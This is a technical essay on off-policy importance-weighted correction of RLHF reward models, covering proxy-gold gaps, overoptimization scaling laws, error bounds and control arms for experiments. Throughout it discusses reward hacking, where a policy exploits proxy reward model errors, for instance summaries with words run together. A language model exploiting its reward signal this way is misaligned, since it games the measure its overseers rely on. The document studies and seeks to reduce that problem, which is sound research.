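# How much off-policy correction of reward models narrows the gap between proxy and gold reward

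## Proxy reward, gold reward and the case for reweighting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. A second model, the reward model, first learns from these judgements to give higher scores to the outputs people prefer. The language model then learns to produce outputs that score highly. The reward model learns from outputs of an early version of the language model but later has to score a much-changed version, so its scores can drift from people's judgements. Off-policy correction is meant to remedy this by retraining the reward model on the same labelled outputs, with more weight on those the language model is now likely to write. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes the method, and its experiments supply most of the direct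 evidence on how well it works.

### The three stages of RLHF

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate examples of good responses and becomes the starting policy. Next, engineers sample two responses to the same prompt from the starting policy and ask a labeller which is better. Each judgement makes a preference pair, and the reward model trains on many thousands of these pairs. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that the reward model gives its responses higher scores.

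*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used this recipe to summarize Reddit posts, with about 65,000 comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Both papers point out that one can repeat the last two stages, collecting fresh comparisons from the latest policy each time. But fresh labels cost money, and most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised policies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

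The reward model's training loss rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, with r the reward model's score:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), averaged over all pairs

When the two responses have equal scores, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 3 points the loss is 0.05, and if it trails by 3 points the loss is 3.05. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Raw scores from two reward models are therefore not comparable until someone puts them on a common scale.

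During reinforcement learning, Stiennon and colleagues did not maximize the score alone. They used

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₁(y|x) ],

where π is the current policy, π₁ the starting policy and β the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the current policy's responses, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy has moved. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. The second reason is the same worry that motivates off-policy correction, but the penalty deals with it by holding the policy near the data, at some cost to how much the policy can learn. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from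 Human Feedback*, note that some recent teams have dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, and warn that doing so with a learned reward model risks letting the policy exploit the model's errors.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Finding out when a reward model goes wrong requires measuring the true quality of the policy's outputs at many points in training, and collecting that many human labels is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large, fixed reward model in place of human labelers. This gold reward model labels the preference pairs used to train a smaller proxy reward model. The policy trains against the proxy, and the gold model then scores the resulting outputs.

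Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, and their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then optimized against the proxy with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

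Their plots put the KL divergence from the initial policy on the horizontal axis and two rewards on the vertical one. Proxy reward keeps climbing. Gold reward climbs with it for a while, flattens and then falls. The vertical distance between the curves is the proxy-gold gap, and the stretch where proxy reward rises while gold reward stalls or falls is overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold curves:

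- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly further optimization reduces it. Setting the slope to zero shows that best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b) with a gold reward of a²/(4b), so halving b doubles the best attainable reward. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gold reward of b times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, then found that it held up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, and they doubted that it holds near the origin.

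Those numbers come from GPT-3-generation models, but later work has found curves of the same shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so this is little evidence for the logarithm in the formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Peak gold reward grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

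Aouad and colleagues also derived a ceiling on the gain in gold reward that depends only on the KL budget, the number of comparisons, the spread of gold rewards and how far responses overlap between prompts. It holds however one fits the proxy, so within their model reweighting a fixed set of pairs could bring a policy closer to the ceiling but could not raise the ceiling itself. Their stylized model gives every response an independent gold reward, so labels carry no information about unlabelled responses. Real reward models do generalize, so the ceiling is better read as a reason to expect fixed labels to limit the gain than as a number to compare with experiments.

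Gao and colleagues separated several reasons why gold reward falls behind proxy reward, two of which matter here. First, the proxy may equal the gold reward plus random noise. Optimization then selects partly for the noise, and under simple assumptions gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but never declines. Second, the policy may move to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data, where what the proxy learned no longer applies. For example, longer answers may have been better in the data, but the policy now writes answers far longer than any of them. Gao and colleagues expected this second cause to account for most of the b term and for the eventual fall in gold reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* uses the same idea to define reward hacking as the breakdown, under optimization, of a correlation between proxy and true reward that exists under a base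 policy.

Reweighting targets the shift in outputs and does not reduce noise. Gao and colleagues calculated how much fresh labels would help with the same shift. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula gives b·d·log k more gold reward than a single round would, assuming a and b stay constant and distances add up across rounds. Off-policy correction is meant to get some of that gain without the new labels.

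The gold setup measures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues also cautioned that reward models may resemble one another in ways that a reward model and a person do not.

### The importance-weighting identity

Suppose we want the proxy's average loss on pairs from the current policy π but hold only pairs from the starting policy π₁. The importance-weighting identity gives the first in terms of the second:

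average over π of loss = average over π₁ of (w × loss)

w = [ π(y⁺|x) π(y⁻|x) ] / [ π₁(y⁺|x) π₁(y⁻|x) ]

The identity follows from writing the left-hand average as a sum over possible pairs, each weighted by its probability under π, and then multiplying and dividing each term by the pair's probability under π₁. The prompt's probability cancels, and so does the label's, as long as the labeller would judge a given pair the same way whichever policy wrote it. The identity also requires π₁ to give some probability to everything π can write. Language models formally meet this condition because their output layer never assigns a probability of exactly zero. In practice, however, a response with near-zero probability under π₁ will not be in the dataset, and reweighting cannot add it.

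In a made-up example, a starting policy writes short and long answers equally often, and four preference pairs reflect this exactly. Training then shifts the policy to 20% short and 80% long, without changing the relative probabilities of answers within each length. Each short answer is now 0.4 times as likely as before, and each long answer 1.6 times as likely. A pair's weight is the product of the ratios for its two answers. The last three columns give the losses of three imaginary proxies.

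| Pair | Weight | Proxy A | Proxy B | Proxy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short, short | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| short, long | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| long, short | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| long, long | 2.56 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unweighted average | | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Weighted average | | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

For proxy A the weighted average is (0.16 × 0.2 + 0.64 × 0.4 + 0.64 × 0.4 + 2.56 × 1.0) / 4 = 0.776. The current policy draws two short answers 4% of the time, a mixed pair 32% and two long ones 64%, so calculating the average directly also gives 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.4 + 0.64 × 1.0 = 0.776.

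One pair in four carries 64% of the weight here. The imbalance can be far worse with real text, because a response's probability is a product over its tokens. If the current policy makes each token of two 40-token summaries 10% more likely, the pair's weight is 1.1^80, or about 2,000. A few pairs can then dominate the loss, which shrinks the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that would give the same precision. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues proved for the reweighted fit grows in proportion to the largest weight, so they flattened the weights heavily in their language-model experiments.

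### When weighting should help

If A and B are the only proxies available, unweighted training picks A, even though A ranks pairs of long answers the wrong way round (its loss there is above 0.69) and the current policy writes mostly long answers. Weighted training picks B. More data of the same kind would not change either choice. If the four pairs were copied a million times, A would still have the lower unweighted loss. If C is also available, both procedures pick it because it has the lowest loss in both rows, so the weights no longer matter.

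Statisticians call the situation without C misspecification, meaning that none of the available models is the true one. Ackermann and colleagues based their method on the assumption that the human reward generally lies outside what the reward model can represent. The best fit on the starting policy's outputs then generally differs from the best fit on the current policy's, even with unlimited labels. They give a formal upper bound on how much worse the unweighted fit does, which limits how much reweighting can help but does not guarantee that it helps.

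Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that weighting matters for parametric models only when they are misspecified. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues extended this result to kernel ridge regression, a much more flexible family, in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023). They showed that the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, whereas the fit with correct weights converges to the best approximation for the test inputs. The two approximations are the same if the family contains the true function. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proved that, for well-specified parametric models, no method beats the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor, and weighting needs more data to do as well. It also showed that the weighted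 fit becomes optimal under certain worst-case misspecification.

The case for reweighting depends on whether a neural reward model is better described as well-specified or misspecified. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to count as approximately well-specified. Ackermann and colleagues assume the opposite. In their illustrative experiment, reweighting worked well for a clearly misspecified model, a network with only four hidden units fitted to a bumpy two-dimensional reward surface. It is much less clear that a language model with a billion parameters is misspecified. Gogolashvili and colleagues expect extra capacity to bring a misspecified model closer to a well-specified one. They also describe a 2019 experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which reweighting affected a deep classifier early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the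 classes. Reward models usually train for a single pass over their data, as Lambert notes, so training may end while reweighting still has an effect.

Ge and colleagues' theorem does not strictly apply to Gao and colleagues' gold labels. The theorem covers labels drawn at random with the model's own probabilities, but the gold model always prefers the higher score, and no finite scores produce a probability of exactly one. This makes little practical difference, since a proxy flexible enough to rank every pair correctly can push its loss towards zero on both old and new outputs. If reweighting helps because the proxy is misspecified, the benefit should shrink as the proxy approaches the gold model in capacity, and the extra variance should reduce it on small datasets.

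## Training a reweighted reward model and its controls

How much reweighting helps a language-model proxy has to be measured by experiment, and the result depends heavily on the baseline. Ackermann and colleagues' procedure, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, alternates long stretches of PPO with occasional retraining of the reward model. In principle the weights go out of date with every policy update, but retraining that often would take far too much compute.

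### The procedure step by step

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, published the code and most of the default settings behind these experiments, as part of an open reproduction of Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work. With Pythia 1B, a language model of about a billion parameters, the steps are:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model for one pass over human-written summaries. This gives the starting policy π₁.
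2. Sample 278,496 pairs of summaries from π₁ at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's own probabilities unaltered.
3. Score both summaries with the gold reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and always mark the higher-scoring one as preferred.
4. Train the proxy for one pass over the pairs, in batches of 64 with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. It begins as a copy of the starting policy with a new output layer that produces a single score.
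5. Run PPO on 100,000 sampled summaries, with a KL penalty of strength β = 0.05 towards π₁.
6. Compute an importance weight for each of the old pairs from the current policy.
7. Retrain the proxy on the old pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.
8. Make the current policy the new KL reference, and reset PPO's value network and optimizer.
9. Go back to step 5, and stop after m rounds of PPO.

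In the first round, the current policy is still the starting policy, so every weight equals one and the proxy is unweighted. A run with m = 2 therefore uses one reweighted proxy, and a run with m = 3 uses two. The main summarization experiments stop at m = 3, or 300,000 samples, the same number used for the ordinary PPO baseline. With the default batch of 512 summaries and four passes over each batch, one round takes roughly 780 gradient steps.

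Step 8 makes two changes that could affect the result even without weighting. The KL penalty is there partly to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate. Ackermann and colleagues reason that the reweighted proxy is most accurate near the current policy, so the penalty should now pull towards that policy. PPO's value network, which predicts the final reward of a partly written response, learned from the old proxy. A new proxy's scores can be much higher or lower overall. Huang and colleagues found that the average score on validation pairs had a standard deviation of 0.94 across four training seeds of a 1B proxy, although accuracy hardly varied. The value network's old predictions and the optimizer's running averages of past gradients are then of little use.

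The reset leaves the value network inaccurate for roughly the next 20,000 samples. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that this is why retraining every 10,000 samples worked much worse than retraining every 100,000.

Sampling temperature also matters when reimplementing the procedure. The pairs are sampled at temperature 1.0, but PPO samples at 0.7, which favours more likely tokens. Weights computed from temperature-1.0 probabilities would therefore correct the training data toward a somewhat wider distribution than the one the proxy scores during PPO.

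Some of the other runs differ from this setup. For Pythia 6.9B, Ackermann and colleagues replaced PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no value network, and they kept the proxy reward model at 1B parameters to save memory. They also ran a chatbot task on Alpaca-Farm, a dataset of instructions and answers, limited to prompts of at most 512 tokens and responses of at most 106.

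### Computing the weights

Written out in full, the importance weight is the probability of a labelled pair under the current policy π divided by its probability under π₁:

w = [ P(x) π(y⁺|x) π(y⁻|x) P(y⁺ beats y⁻|x) ] / [ P(x) π₁(y⁺|x) π₁(y⁻|x) P(y⁺ beats y⁻|x) ]

The prompt and label terms cancel, which leaves the shorter formula given earlier. It is especially easy to see why the label term cancels with gold labels. The gold model always prefers the same response from a given pair, so, ties aside, the label's probability is one in both the numerator and the denominator.

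In practice, one computes each pair's weight by summing the token log-probabilities of both responses under π, subtracting the same sum under π₁, and exponentiating the result. The sums under π₁ never change, so one can store them after the first retraining. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it makes log-probabilities unrepeatable. With dropout on, the weights would differ from 1 even for two identical policies. Their code also pads each response after its end-of-text marker, and the sums should exclude this padding.

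Weighted Preference Optimization, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024 for training without a separate reward model, multiplies the loss by the current policy's probabilities without dividing by those of the starting policy, π₁. A short, bland summary that was always likely therefore gets a large weight even if training has not made it more likely. Ackermann and colleagues show that this weighting corrects for the distribution shift only if the starting policy gives every response the same probability.

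The division limits which data one can use, because it requires the probability of each response under the policy that wrote it. The original human-labelled summarization data could not be used with a single π₁, because its training split compares 47 different pairings of policies, by Huang and colleagues' count.

### What the error bound covers

The theoretical support for the method is a bound on the reweighted proxy's loss. Let L(r) be the average loss of a proxy r on pairs from the current policy. Let r_w be the proxy that minimizes the weighted loss on N old pairs, and r* the best proxy in the model family for the current policy. If no pair's unweighted loss exceeds C and no weight exceeds W, then with probability at least 1 − δ

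L(r_w) − L(r*) ≤ 4 W ℜ_N + W C √( (2/N) ln(2/δ) ).

Here ℜ_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the model family can fit random labels on N pairs. It shrinks towards zero as N grows, provided the model's parameters stay bounded. So with enough pairs, the reweighted proxy becomes as good on the current policy's outputs as the best proxy in the family.

The largest weight, W, multiplies both terms. It enters the proof because replacing one pair can change the average loss by W·C/N instead of C/N, and because weighting can make the loss up to W times as sensitive to changes in the scores. Setting W = 1 gives the ordinary bound for a proxy trained and tested on the same policy's outputs.

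With 278,496 pairs and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.005 × W × C. If scores lie between −5 and 5, the largest possible loss C is about 10, so the term is 0.05 when W = 1 and 0.5 when W = 10. In the earlier example, a 10% change in each token's probability was enough to produce a weight of 2,000, which makes the term about 100. The bound is then uninformative, because the loss cannot exceed 10. Keeping the term at its W = 1 value takes W² times as many pairs.

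The theorem also describes a slightly different procedure from the one in the experiments. Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which makes W small, but the flattened fit no longer converges to r*. The proof also assumes that the current policy is fixed before the pairs are drawn, whereas in the experiments the policy has trained against a proxy fitted to those same pairs, so the weights depend on the data they multiply. This probably makes the true error larger than the bound implies, though it is hard to say by how much.

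Ackermann and colleagues caution that removing this source of error from the reward model does not guarantee that RLHF converges to the best policy. The bound applies to the proxy's loss at one point in training, and PPO can still go wrong between retrainings.

### Running time

On eight A100 GPUs, three rounds with Pythia 1B took 653 minutes, 19% more than the 549 minutes for ordinary PPO with the same number of samples. PPO itself takes 507 minutes in both cases, most of it spent generating text. Training the first proxy takes 42 minutes. Each of the two retrainings takes another 42, plus about 10 to compute the weights.

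Retraining twice with every weight set to one would therefore bring the total to about 633 minutes. This control would take slightly less time than the method it tests.

### The arms of a clean comparison

The full method differs from ordinary PPO in using a new KL reference, a fresh value network and optimizer, a newly trained proxy, and the weights. To attribute a gain to the weights, we need a set of training runs, or arms, that introduce these changes separately.

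| Arm | Proxy after the first round | KL reference | Value network and optimizer | Run in the 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proxy | unchanged | starting policy | kept | yes |
| Fixed proxy, value reset | unchanged | starting policy | reset | yes |
| Fixed proxy, reference reset | unchanged | current policy | kept | yes |
| Fixed proxy, both resets | unchanged | current policy | reset | no |
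| Unweighted retraining | old pairs, every weight one | current policy | reset | no |
| Reweighted retraining | old pairs, importance weights | current policy | reset | yes |
| Ceiling | fresh gold-labelled pairs from the current policy | current policy | reset | no |

Ackermann and colleagues ran each reset separately with the original proxy, on one random seed. Both resets affected the results, and resetting the reference alone produced much of the method's gain. Their 2026 follow-up treats the reference reset with a fixed proxy as a method in its own right, and credits a group working on mathematical reasoning with proposing it at about the same time. The 2025 ablations did not test the two resets together. They could interact, since a policy free to move further from its starting point also depends more on an accurate value network. The question is simpler with GRPO, which has no value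 network to reset.

The value reset may not be the same in every arm. In Huang and colleagues' code, the value network starts as a copy of the reward model. If a reset follows the same rule, the value network becomes a copy of the old proxy in the fixed-proxy arm and a copy of the new one in the reweighted arm. An arm with unweighted retraining avoids this mismatch with the reweighted arm, because its value network would also start from a newly trained proxy.

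Unweighted retraining can change the proxy even though it minimizes the same loss on the same pairs. The second run starts from a different random output layer and sees the pairs in a different order, so the new proxy makes somewhat different errors. This matters once a policy has learned to exploit the errors of one particular proxy. In two of Huang and colleagues' 1B runs, for instance, the policy drifted far from its starting point and began to write summaries with the words run together without spaces. A proxy trained from another seed might well score such text lower, and gold reward would then recover without reweighting. If retraining instead continues from the previous proxy, the unweighted arm measures the effect of a second pass over the data. In either case the reweighted arm gets the same benefit, and only the unweighted control can separate that benefit from the effect of the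 weights.

The ceiling arm shows how much there is to gain from training on the right outputs. The closest equivalent in the 2025 study is a baseline from Lang and colleagues (2024), which retrains the proxy on samples from the current policy but generates its own labels. It draws ten responses per prompt, groups those that agree in meaning, and prefers a response from the largest group to one from another group. A ceiling needs gold labels instead, because the baseline's labels reflect agreement among the policy's own outputs and would reward a fault that most of them share.

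Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran this kind of arm on a smaller scale. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxies 70 or 160 million and their gold model 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they sampled pairs of responses from the latest policy for 1,000 instructions, labelled them with the gold model and trained a new proxy. Gold scores rose from round to round, but for most variants the gains shrank after the third, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Fresh labels therefore don't close the proxy-gold gap completely, and it would be unfair to expect reweighting to.

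Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of combining data from the different rounds, and keeping all the pairs worked much better than keeping only a sample of constant size. The ceiling for measuring the effect of the weights, however, should use only new pairs, in the same number as the old dataset, because importance weighting is meant to approximate such a dataset. Adding the new pairs to the old ones would mix the benefit of the right distribution with the benefit of more labels.

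Labeling responses with a gold model takes little effort, but generating them takes time. A full-size ceiling needs about 557,000 new responses per retraining. At the pace of the PPO stage (100,000 samples in 169 minutes, including the updates), generating them would take nearly 16 hours on the same machines, although sampling alone should be faster.

### The share of the gap closed

With these arms in hand, one can express the effect of the weights as a fraction of what fresh labels would achieve:

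share of the gap closed = (reweighted − unweighted) / (ceiling − unweighted)

Each term is the same metric, such as policy-sample accuracy or gold win rate, measured in a different arm. "Unweighted" means the unweighted-retraining arm, with both resets. Using ordinary PPO there would attribute the effects of the resets and the new proxy to the weights. If the gold win rates were 60% for unweighted retraining, 66% for reweighted retraining and 72% for the ceiling, the share would be 6/12, or one half. A share of zero means the weights had no effect, and a negative share means they made the result worse, which could happen if a few large weights dominated the loss.

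The published results give no value for this share, since the 2025 study reports neither the unweighted-retraining arm nor the ceiling.

A ratio of two differences is also a noisy thing to estimate. If the three arms are independent and each average has standard error s, the standard error of a share S is approximately

s √( 1 + S² + (1 − S)² ) / (ceiling − unweighted).

In the 2025 study, ordinary PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over three seeds, so s is about 1.6. The share of one half in the example above would then have a standard error of 0.16. If the ceiling were only 4 points above the unweighted arm, the standard error would be 0.48 and the estimate would be nearly useless.

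Each of those three seeds had its own starting policy and preference pairs, which may explain much of the spread. It would help to run the first round once per seed and start every arm from the resulting policy, since the arms with the default KL penalty don't differ before the first retraining. This also saves computation and lets one test all the proxies on the same responses at the first retraining. After that, each arm has its own policy, so a difference in accuracy may only mean that one policy's outputs are harder to rank.

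## Measuring reward model accuracy on the policy's own outputs

Reweighting changes the proxy reward model, so it should first affect how well the proxy's scores agree with the gold model's on the current policy's responses. Checking this requires gold scores for a few thousand new responses, which takes far less compute than training a policy in every arm.

### Two measures of agreement

Policy-sample accuracy is the share of response pairs drawn from the current policy that the proxy and the gold model rank the same way. With r the proxy's score, g the gold score and π the current policy, Ackermann and colleagues define it as

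accuracy = average of 1[ r and g order y₁ and y₂ the same way ], with y₁ and y₂ both drawn from π(·|x),

where the bracket equals 1 if the two models agree and 0 if they don't. Random guessing gives 50%.

In their 2026 follow-up, Ackermann and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry loss on policy samples as their measure. This is the reward model's training loss, computed on new pairs that the current policy generates and the gold model labels.

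The same data can be used for both. One samples two responses to each of several thousand held-out prompts, scores them with both the proxy and gold reward models, and compares the score differences within each pair. The sampling temperature should match the one used in reinforcement learning, which was 0.7 in the 2025 experiments. At 0.01, the temperature of their final evaluations, the two responses in most pairs would be nearly identical. Exact duplicates have no correct ranking and should be left out, but their number is worth reporting because it grows as the policy's outputs become less varied.

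With 4,096 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. The difference in accuracy between two proxies has a standard error of 1.0 point if they are tested on separate sets of that size. This falls to 0.5 points if they are tested on the same pairs and rank a tenth of them differently.

Accuracy and loss can give conflicting results. In the made-up example below, each entry is the proxy's score for the gold-preferred response minus its score for the other, so a negative entry is a ranking error.

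| Pair | Proxy D | Proxy E | Proxy F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 | −1 | −4 | −0.1 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Bradley-Terry loss | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

Proxy F has the lowest loss but the worst accuracy, because its two errors have tiny margins and its correct rankings have large ones. Proxy E is proxy D with every score multiplied by four, so its rankings are the same. But one large-margin error now has a loss of 4.02, which raises the average above 0.69, the loss a proxy would get by scoring everything equally.

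Multiplying each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen on separate pairs to minimize the loss, removes differences of scale. For pairs like these, that would bring the loss for both D and E to 0.50. The raw scale still matters in PPO, since scores four times as large make the same KL penalty four times weaker relative to the scores. I would therefore keep both measures, because accuracy shows whether the rankings are right and the loss shows how confident the proxy is in the wrong ones.

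### The two-dimensional experiment

The 2025 study reports policy-sample accuracy only for a small illustrative problem. It has no prompts, and a response is simply a point a = (a₀, a₁) in a square that runs from −1.5 to 1.5 in each direction. The gold reward is

g(a) = | ‖a‖ − 0.7 | + sin(4π a₀) + sin(6π a₁),

where ‖a‖ is the distance from the centre. The sine terms complete six waves across the square in one direction and nine in the other, which gives a surface with about 54 bumps. The proxy is a network with one hidden layer of four units, or 17 adjustable numbers in all. It cannot reproduce such a surface, so the proxy is misspecified by design.

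The starting policy is a Gaussian centred in the square, with a variance of 0.7 in each direction. Ackermann and colleagues trained the proxy for 50 passes over preference pairs from this policy, then ran PPO with policy and value networks of two 64-unit layers. After every 200,000 samples, they retrained the proxy on the old pairs with unflattened importance weights.

The first proxy was accurate on the starting policy's samples, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed. Gold reward rose at first and then declined. The retrained proxy was more accurate around the current policy, and PPO could improve the policy further. After three rounds the policy was close to optimal, while the uncorrected run had stalled. The paper describes these changes in accuracy without giving percentages.

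The problem suits importance weighting unusually well because the proxy is undersized and the starting policy covers the whole square. Even at the corners, the policy's density is about 4% of its value at the centre. Some labelled pairs are therefore likely to be near wherever PPO goes, which is much less certain for text.

The comparison is also with ordinary PPO rather than unweighted retraining, so some of the recovery could come simply from training a new proxy. The weights are still the most plausible explanation here, because one small network is bound to fit the full surface poorly.

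The paper reports gold win rates and gold scores for its language models, but not the reward model's accuracy on policy samples before or after retraining. Its abstract says that the correction produces a more accurate reward model, which improves the policy. The paper shows the gain in accuracy only on the two-dimensional problem. The language-model experiments differ from that problem in the respects that matter, because they use a proxy with a billion parameters and raise the weights to the power 0.001.

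### A fixed proxy can become more accurate

The 2026 follow-up measures agreement on a language model's own outputs, but it keeps the proxy fixed. Ackermann and colleagues trained the proxy on gold-labelled pairs without weighting, then used a simplified form of GRPO to train Pythia 1B on the Reddit summarization task (TL;DR). They reset the KL reference to the current policy every 200 gradient steps by default.

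The study tracked three quantities during training. The first was the gradient norm, the size of the gradient of expected proxy reward with respect to the policy's parameters. The second was the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on summaries sampled from the current policy and labelled by the gold model. The third was sharpness, the largest drop in proxy reward across 32 random changes to the policy's parameters.

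After each reset, the gradient norm spiked and proxy reward rose quickly. Once proxy reward had levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and the loss on policy samples fell together. The next period then started from a policy whose outputs the proxy scored more reliably. The proxy had not been retrained, so the improvement came entirely from a change in the policy's outputs.

Their explanation starts from the assumption that gold reward changes gradually, so that two responses within a distance δ of each other differ in gold reward by at most Lδ. If the proxy separates two such responses by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ, then it is overconfident about that pair. Let P be the share of the policy's pairs for which this happens. The proxy's loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

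2 ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² P.

With Lδ = 0.5, K = 3 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.02. A policy at a narrow peak of the proxy's reward produces many of these pairs. Long training at a plateau tends to move the policy towards broader peaks, where small changes to a response change the proxy's reward less.

The bound holds in only one direction. A policy on a broad peak avoids this kind of error, but the paper acknowledges that the peak may still be in the wrong place. Its theory also assumes a Gaussian policy over continuous actions and a meaningful distance between responses, which is hard to define for text. I think the measured loss is stronger evidence than the derivation.

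That measurement does not show how much the rankings improved. If a policy's responses to a prompt become more alike late in a period, their proxy scores move closer together and the proxy's errors become less confident. In the table above, going from proxy E's differences to proxy D's cuts the loss from 0.82 to 0.51 without correcting any rankings. Reporting policy-sample accuracy alongside the loss would show how much the rankings improved.

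Reference resets seem to recover some of the agreement lost earlier in training without making the proxy more reliable than it was on the starting policy. In another test, with Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 4,096 gold-labelled pairs, Ackermann and colleagues penalized the gradient norm directly, and a strong penalty brought the loss below its value at the start of training. They did not observe this with reference resets or with an ordinary KL penalty.

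For off-policy correction, the consequence is that a rise in accuracy during training says little about the weights, since the full method resets the KL reference too. A valid test has to hold the policy fixed:

1. Save the policy at the end of the first PPO round.
2. Draw one set of response pairs from it and another from the starting policy, using the same held-out prompts.
3. Label both sets with the gold model.
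4. Score both sets with an unweighted and a reweighted proxy, each newly trained on the old pairs.

If weighting helps because the proxy is misspecified, the reweighted proxy should do better than the unweighted one on the saved policy's pairs and somewhat worse on the starting policy's, where unweighted training already aims for the best fit. An equal gain on both sets would instead suggest a lucky training seed, and training each proxy with several seeds would show how much accuracy varies between them. Each set of 4,096 pairs needs 8,192 responses, which would take about 14 minutes at the pace of the 2025 study's PPO stage.

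### From accuracy to gold reward

A more accurate proxy does not necessarily produce a better policy. In the 2026 runs, policies trained with reference resets reached a higher gold reward than policies trained without them, even though the Bradley-Terry loss was the same, so something besides average agreement affected the outcome.

One candidate is how far apart the proxy places the responses that a policy is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call this reward variance. For a given prompt it equals

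½ × average of ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )², with y₁ and y₂ drawn from the policy.

Policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO learn from differences between scores. If all the likely responses get nearly the same score, the gradient is almost zero, even if the reward model ranks them correctly. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to both proxy and gold reward.

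They also proved that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. The accurate model ranks every response correctly but gives all likely responses nearly equal scores. The inaccurate one gets nearly all the rankings wrong but scores one good response much higher than the rest, so the policy quickly learns to produce it. This extreme example shows that accuracy alone cannot guarantee fast learning.

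They used Pythia 2.8B as the policy and ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold model. They trained five proxies on the same prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset whose responses come from other language models. For a varying share of the prompts, they replaced those responses with pairs sampled from the initial policy. They put all the scores on a common scale before the comparison.

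| Training pairs from the policy | Accuracy on policy samples | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |

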